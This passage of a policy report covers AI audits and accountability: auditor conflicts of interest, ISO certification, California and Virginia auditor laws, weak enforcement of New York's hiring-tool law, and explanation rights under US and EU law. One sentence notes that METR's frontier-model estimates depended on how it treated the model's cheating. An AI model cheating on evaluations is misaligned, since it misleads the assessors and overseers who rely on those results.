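3. Engineers went back to a random selection of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, whose readings clustered just below the legal limits. These auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't just come from hiring more honest people.

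The factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. The average drop was modest, and the largest cuts came from the worst polluters. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

### How far Gujarat's results apply to AI

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that changing this arrangement can fix them. The conflict of interest isn't specific to pollution, but three features of the Gujarat system made it easier to fix there than it would be for some AI audits.

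Back-checks work well for chimney emissions because an engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney and expect a similar reading. They would work nearly as well for a hiring tool's impact ratios, since another statistician could repeat the calculation from the same records. To check one in five of the 44 published reports, New York would have had to repeat only nine. Assessments of frontier models are much harder to repeat. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a gap between two assessors' figures wouldn't show that either had been dishonest.

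A second audit meant to check the first may rely on data the company supplied, as the first did. If an employer leaves out the records of rejected women, both auditors will calculate the same wrong ratio. To catch this, the second auditor would have to draw its own sample from the live system.

The factories had a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth, because they faced legal limits and a regulator that could close them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an honest report of a bad result wouldn't oblige an employer to change anything. Random assignment would probably make New York's audits more accurate, but it would do less to make the tools fairer.

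Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from. There are probably enough for bias audits, which need ordinary statistics. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them already work closely with the developers.

### What an ISO certificate attests

Companies often point to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of outside scrutiny. The standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to run an AI management system, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. The company decides which of its activities the system covers, assesses their risks and their effects on people, and chooses controls. It must then check whether the controls work, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

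A certifier typically reviews the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The certificate means that the management system met the standard within a stated scope, which may be only one product or part of the business.

The certificate doesn't mean that any model is accurate, safe or fair. Suppose a hiring-software company decides to test for bias every three months and to accept an impact ratio of 0.7. The certifier would check that the company did the tests, recorded the results and followed its own process for dealing with them. The certifier wouldn't run a bias test, and the standard sets no minimum ratio. The certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone at the company is responsible for the tests.

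ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must use auditors who understand AI systems and their risks, and must allow enough time for each audit. The general rules require that someone other than the auditors decide whether to grant the certificate. A certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it.

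Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, check whether certifiers follow these rules. Most specialist auditors get less supervision than this. However, certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer has to check whether a certifier is accredited. The company being certified still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays its accreditation body.

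Some newer products combine checks on management with tests of behaviour. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents. It pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Both organisations gain if companies buy it, but regular testing addresses the main gap in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

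### New controls in California and Virginia

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The ban covers only audits that are done on behalf of someone else and that examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition describes it more broadly, as applying to anyone who conducts an AI audit. Under the law, a firm that checks whether a developer follows California's frontier AI law would have to register, but a laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack probably wouldn't.

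Registration isn't a test of competence. An auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure, and pays a fee. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The real demands come afterwards:

- The auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
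- It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Its report must list the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access or evidence.
- It must keep its reports and supporting evidence for at least 10 years.

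The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register or refer them to the Attorney General. The law also protects auditors' employees who report violations. Licensed accountants meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them.

Legislators weakened an important conflict-of-interest rule before passing the law. According to CalMatters, an earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor hoping to join an AI company could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

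The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary status called "independent verification organisation". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for choosing organisations and procedures for suspending them, but sets no deadline for designating one.

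Candidates will have to show expertise in assessing AI risks, a way of managing conflicts of interest, and independence from the companies they assess. They may take payment from those companies at market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but auditors could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

No company has to hire one of these organisations, but it may want to, because an audit that followed the law's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. How much this protects the company will depend on how strict the standards are. The working groups that help develop them must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

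The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's sponsor as Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. BSA, which represents software companies, objected that a framework for a single state was premature. It welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and the power to develop minimum standards. Software companies would have had to pay to meet such standards, but BSA has a point about duplication, since a developer could face different rules for auditors in each state.

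Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The act, as printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for verification organisations and report by 1 November 2026. The commission is required to consider licensing only if it first recommends one.

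Some audits will take place before these controls do. Companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may assess a developer or what independence requires. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap is real, even though established firms would benefit from such rules.

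### Pooled funding and the risk of shutting people out

California's laws leave companies to choose and pay their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes moving both tasks to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditing firms, and some of the fees would help new firms enter the market.

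Under the proposal, a neutral body would assign auditors and a common fund would pay them, two of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested. The proposal would probably work best if the clearinghouse also repeated some of the auditors' tests, since the back-checks in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to be accurate, not just indifferent to the client. Its main weakness is that the fees are voluntary. A developer that fears a strict auditor could stay out, and large developers that joined could threaten to leave and stop paying. Compulsory fees would solve this, but Congress would have to impose them.

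Accreditation will exclude some of the people most willing to criticise companies if a licence requires high fees, long experience or the methods of established firms. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, had no licence and no client when they tested face-analysis software for *Gender Shades*. Companies could also start using licensing as a reason to refuse access to unlicensed researchers or dismiss their findings.

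California's register avoids most of this. The ban shouldn't apply to a researcher who tests a public product and publishes the results, because that researcher isn't auditing a company's internal controls on someone else's behalf. SB 813 also expressly counts academic institutions and non-profits as possible AI auditors. The registration rules could still burden a university team that a company invites inside to check its compliance with state law, since the team would have to register and keep its evidence for 10 years.

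A licence makes most sense for audits that a law requires, because companies and regulators rely on them and an incompetent auditor can do real damage. Outside researchers who need no licence could still be sued for testing a company's product. Groves and colleagues note that US anti-hacking law and platforms' terms of service can put people at legal risk for collecting data without permission, and they want explicit legal protection for auditors.

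## What happens when companies do not comply

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year, but an employer that skips the audit may not be penalised. Someone outside the company has to know that it uses such a tool, and it has to be clear that the law applies. A complaint or an inspection must then bring the case to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has to recognise the violation and impose a penalty large enough to matter. Most potential cases seem to have ended early in this process.

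### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers (about 5%) had posted a bias audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Both rates look very low for a legal requirement.

But nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Suppose two companies use the same software to score applicants. One needs an audit because it lets the score outweigh everything else. The other says it doesn't need one because its recruiters give more weight to the interview. An outsider can't see how much weight the recruiters give the score, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the company's answer.

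Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell whether a company without a posted audit has broken the law. The company may not use a hiring tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, since employers may send it to applicants by email or mail.

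Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly. A published audit with low impact ratios could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to give the score less formal weight, even if recruiters keep following it.

### Two complaints in two years

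The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's law on automated hiring tools. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit. It received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

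The figure comes from the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies and published a review of the department's work in December 2025. The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

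*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that three of the 12 test calls got through. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be well above or below 75%. Even if three-quarters of real complaints were lost, the two that arrived would imply only about eight complaints in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Better call routing would help, but the larger problem is probably that rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them or that the law required an audit.

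### The faults the city missed

The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but a few borderline judgements can't explain such a large difference.

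According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether companies had broken the law, though both were available.

Another weakness was how the department chose which companies to check. It took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. Employers that had posted nothing could not appear on these lists, so a company with a flawed audit was more likely to be checked than a company with no audit.

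Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help and stronger reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Their concern about weak enforcement is still justified, because the promised reforms would do little about employers that post nothing and attract no complaints.

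### The department in 2026

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given him more money and staff. In March, Levine told the City Council that the department had carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the past year (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). In May, he said that it had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history (Levine, 2026, testimony with the same title).

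The department has since won some very large cases. The NYC Mayor's Office announced the biggest in September, in *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). The department has also punished firms in the hiring business. In a case over illegal advance fees, a court ordered the employment agency CMP to pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

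Hiring software has had much less attention. The mayor's first executive orders on consumer protection dealt with hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Levine's testimony in March and May listed cases against delivery apps, restaurants, a solar company and others, but did not mention Local Law 144 or any case under it. The department's new data division will focus on pay and working hours, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

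This could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and the council is considering a bill to create an office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

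As of early December 2026, however, there is no public sign that the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144, which has been in force for more than three years.

Levine may also doubt that this kind of law works. In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech on pricing and wages, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" are the answer to large imbalances of power. He prefers simple limits, such as the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, which applies whatever an app's algorithm calculates. A hiring law on this model would limit unequal results, which Local Law 144 doesn't do, and the department could enforce that limit directly.

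### What an employer risks by skipping the audit

The penalty that an employer can expect is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size:

expected penalty = p × F

New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties* sets a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so an employer that used one tool every day for a year could owe up to $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

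In this example, an audit costs $20,000, which is a hypothetical figure and not a market price. The table compares two possible fines at the maximum daily rate, one for a full year and one for only 30 days, which might be all the city could prove.

| Chance of a fine | Expected penalty, full year ($546,500) | Expected penalty, 30 days ($44,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $547 | $44 |
| 1% | $5,465 | $440 |
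| 4% | $21,860 | $1,760 |
| 10% | $54,650 | $4,400 |
| 50% | $273,250 | $22,000 |

An employer that cared only about money would buy the audit if the expected penalty were higher than $20,000. For the full-year fine, the chance of being fined would have to exceed about 3.7%, or one violator in 27. For the 30-day fine, it would have to exceed 45%. If the city charged only $500 a day for a full year, the threshold would be about 11%.

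The maximum fine is therefore large enough to make an audit worthwhile, even if the city caught only a small share of violators. The problem is that the chance of getting caught has so far looked much lower than 3.7%. Raising the maximum would do little while the city fines nobody. Better monitoring would not raise the expected penalty for breaking commitments that carry none, such as the White House accord on frontier models.

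Several employers can rely on one audit of a vendor's tool, which makes complying cheaper. If an employer's share came to $1,000, even a 0.2% chance of the full-year fine would justify paying for the audit. But publishing bad results could lead to a lawsuit, a cost the table leaves out.

Employers may also underestimate the fine. Each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer that screened 10,000 people in a year without telling them could in theory owe almost $15 million.

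### The department's defence

Levine's predecessor, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was the wrong body for this job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed. She also described the bias audit as a new concept that was undefined at the time. The department had chosen to educate employers first, and it later told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

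The department's labour office was short of staff. It had 44 people in April 2024, including 19 investigators, according to citymeetings.nyc's *What was the amount of restitution recovered for workers last year* (2024). In 2023 the office had recovered $12 million for 9,580 workers. A case under Local Law 144 would have required investigators to find out how much weight a company's recruiters gave to a score, and the law's penalty clause provides for civil penalties but no compensation for applicants. A manager could reasonably assign an investigator to unpaid wages instead.

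The lack of resources is a weaker excuse for the review of the 32 companies. The department had already decided to do that work, the documents were public, and another city office could have helped with the technical questions. The department's claim that violations are not widespread also has little support, because it had looked only at employers with posted audits and had received two complaints.

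Accounts differ on whether the department could have gone further. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller later concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The comptroller's reading seems more likely, since the department itself said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

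### Fines under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has more money and power than New York's department. The platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also open a case without a complaint or an audit.

The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three faults. X sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. Its public archive of adverts lacked important information, such as who had paid for them. X also unnecessarily obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data. It challenged the decision in court in February 2026.

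Audits did not uncover these faults. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, months before the first DSA audit reports were published. BDO's later audit of X could not have confirmed them because it gave no conclusions on matters under investigation.

The auditors of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok also withheld some of their conclusions because of the Commission's investigations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal against moderation decisions. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company had not properly assessed the harm.

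X's first auditor, FTI, criticised the company's assessment of the risks of its recommendations. More than a year later, in January 2026, the Commission extended its own investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender system. The Commission may have had other reasons, but FTI's report would have given it a useful lead.

Audits of pornography sites show that audit opinions can be unreliable leads for regulators. In May 2025 the Commission opened investigations into several sites, including Pornhub and Stripchat, over children's access to them. In the audit round published later that year, Pornhub failed on protecting minors, but Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. Opening an investigation doesn't prove a breach, so Stripchat's auditor may have been right. But a regulator that relied on audit opinions to choose its cases would not have investigated Stripchat.

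Companies can also avoid a fine by promising to change. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advert archive after the company made legally binding commitments to improve it. Such commitments fix a problem sooner than a court battle would, but other platforms can see that they can wait until the Commission objects. The X case took almost two years from the start of the investigation to the fine.

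### Lawsuits by rejected applicants

Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit, but they can sue for discrimination under other laws. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, criticises the current administration for attacking disparate impact law. If federal agencies bring fewer disparate impact cases, private lawyers will have to bring a larger share.

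The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

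In July 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, which could make Workday itself liable, whereas Local Law 144 puts no duties on developers. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the group could be enormous. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

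A lawsuit can get around some of the obstacles in New York. A court can order a company to hand over records, and a claim doesn't depend on whether the employer thinks Local Law 144 applies. A lawsuit can also cover age discrimination, which the city's bias audits don't test for. A company could therefore lose a case like Mobley's even if its tool had a perfect New York audit.

But applicants still have to suspect that something is wrong. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case, which Wright and colleagues describe as the first over algorithmic hiring bias. According to the EEOC, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger candidate. Few tools follow a rule that crude, and applicants can't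 tell from one or two rejections that a tool scores people like them slightly lower. To show this, they need data on thousands of people, expert witnesses and often years in court.

### False claims about AI products

Regulators have found it easier to act against companies that make false claims about their AI. Ordinary law already bans misleading adverts, so regulators don't have to show that a special AI law covers the product. The claim is public, so the regulator only has to ask the company for evidence to support it.

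In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of falsely advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC put the number of people at about 100,000. The settlement over this advertising requires the company to have proper testing to support any future claims about accuracy or bias.

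The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on ordinary writing, the tool was 53% accurate, little better than chance. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by US financial regulators that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

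This approach works only against companies that make claims. A developer that has never tested its hiring tool for bias could avoid such a case by not mentioning bias in its adverts. The penalties have also been light. The FTC's orders against IntelliVision and Workado imposed no fine, although either company could face civil penalties if it breaks its order.

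## What companies must explain about automated decisions

A company can avoid false-advertising charges by saying nothing about its AI, but other laws require it to tell people something about the software it uses to evaluate them. People often call these duties a "right to explanation", but the laws require four different things. Suppose a bank rejects Maria's loan application because its software scored it 540, below the cut-off of 600.

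| What a law can ask for | What it might look like in Maria's case | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use automated software to assess loan applications." | All applicants |
| General description | "The software estimates how likely you are to miss payments from your income, debts and repayment history. Staff review borderline cases." | All applicants, or those who ask |
| Individual reasons | "We refused you because your debts are high for your income and you missed two payments last year." | Maria |
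| Technical documents | Error rates, a description of the training data, and a warning that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories | The bank or a regulator |

If the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, only the individual reasons would alert Maria to the mistake.

### Refused credit in the United States

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice can either give the reasons or tell applicants that they may request them. If the notice doesn't give the reasons, applicants have 60 days to ask for them, and the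 lender then has 30 days to answer.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes Regulation B, which implements the Act, as barring lenders from citing their "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score. A lender that told Maria only that she scored 540 would therefore break the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

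The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Maria could learn that her debts mattered but not how far she would have to reduce them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit file. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and tells Maria that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that this duty also applies to employers, landlords and insurers.

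The CFPB used to explain how these rules applied to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders couldn't use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A 2023 circular added that a reason chosen from the regulation's sample form satisfies the duty only if it is specific and was a principal reason for the decision.

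In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), without disputing their content. It has also archived the 2023 circular. The Act and the regulation still require specific principal reasons, so a lender can't safely treat these changes as permission to use a model it can't explain. But it has less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce the requirement.

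A further rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Under it, the ECOA does not authorise claims based on disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*. The main changes don't concern adverse action notices, so Maria keeps her right to reasons. But if those reasons revealed a neutral rule that mostly excluded women, the CFPB would no longer regard the unequal result alone as a violation of the Act.

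### California and Colorado from January 2027

Starting on 1 January 2027, companies must comply with both California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

California requires a business to notify people when or before it collects their personal information for an automated decision. The notice must explain what information affects the output, how the business uses the output, what role a human plays and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

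These rules would probably do little for Maria, although they list lending among the decisions they cover. They apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making. If a loan officer understands the score, reviews the other evidence and has the power to change the result, the rules don't apply. California's privacy law also exempts information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that information includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant.

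Colorado covers more decisions than California. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that it also covers some data that California exempts. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the replacement.

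The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as lending, housing, jobs or insurance. That means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In Maria's case, the law would work like this:

1. The developer gives the bank documents on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations, along with the information the bank needs for its own disclosures.
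2. The bank tells applicants that it uses the software. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. Within 30 days of refusing Maria, the bank describes the decision and the software's role in plain language. It also tells her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.
4. Maria can ask to correct factual errors and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't demand a correction of the score itself.

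The law doesn't expressly require companies to give reasons for a refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, would require specific and accurate principal reasons. If a reason is a score or an inference, the company would have to disclose it and the data behind it. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a higher deposit because software puts the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose that figure and say that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score.

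Under the draft, a company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons is breaking the law. The CFPB's withdrawn circular took a similar position. The draft could make compliance difficult for a bank whose supplier withholds details as trade secrets, which the law allows as long as the supplier tells the bank it is doing so. A lender that already gives Maria proper reasons under the ECOA would only have to add the information Colorado requires about the software and her rights.

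The state revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. The revised draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw (2026) objects to this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may have reached the same result independently.

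Crenshaw is right that the presumption would cover some independent decisions, but a company can rebut it with evidence of a real review. Without the presumption, companies could declare their software advisory, as employers can under New York City's hiring law. Crenshaw also fears that disclosing final scores would help people reverse-engineer a model. The worry is reasonable for fraud detection but weaker for ordinary credit scores, which US lenders already have to disclose.

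Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time post.

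### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People must usually be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

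Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such decision-making when they collect the data, or generally within a month if the data come from somewhere else. Under Article 15, people can request the same information. In each case, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes a long dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 doesn't mention one, but Recital 71 does. Recitals are introductory text that guides how the law is interpreted but doesn't create duties by itself. France and Hungary have written such a right into national law.

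SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sends them to lenders, which decide whether to lend. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about its data on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to it because its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in case C-634/21. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. The score also significantly affected the woman because lenders drew strongly on it and almost always refused applicants with low scores. The court also found that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency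 that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

The ruling sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. If Maria's bank refused 98% of applicants below 600, the score would almost certainly count. If loan officers approved a third of those applicants after a proper review, a court could rule either way.

### What the person must be told, and trade secrets

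In February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't afford it. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or list every step of the calculation. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome. Maria's bank might tell her, for example, that she would have passed if her debts had been €3,000 lower.

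According to State and colleagues, regulators had already said that companies can't use trade secrets as a reason to refuse to provide any information. The court added that a company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't settle the matter in advance by generally excluding trade secrets, as an Austrian provision had done. Maria might still never see the protected details, but the authority or a court would decide that instead of the bank.

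After this ruling, the EU requires more explanation than the US when a decision is fully automated, because a US lender only has to name the factors behind it. When a loan officer actually makes the decision, these GDPR duties don't apply, but a US lender must still give reasons.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend these GDPR articles, but the Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision.

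### The AI Act and recommender systems

Article 86 of the AI Act will help people whose cases fall outside the GDPR because a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. If such a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

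Maria probably can't use Article 86 yet, because it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. The article itself may formally have applied since August 2026, since it is in a different chapter of the Act from the Annex III requirements that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027.

Article 13 of the same Act requires a developer to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. Maria's bank would receive these instructions, but Article 13 gives her no right to them.

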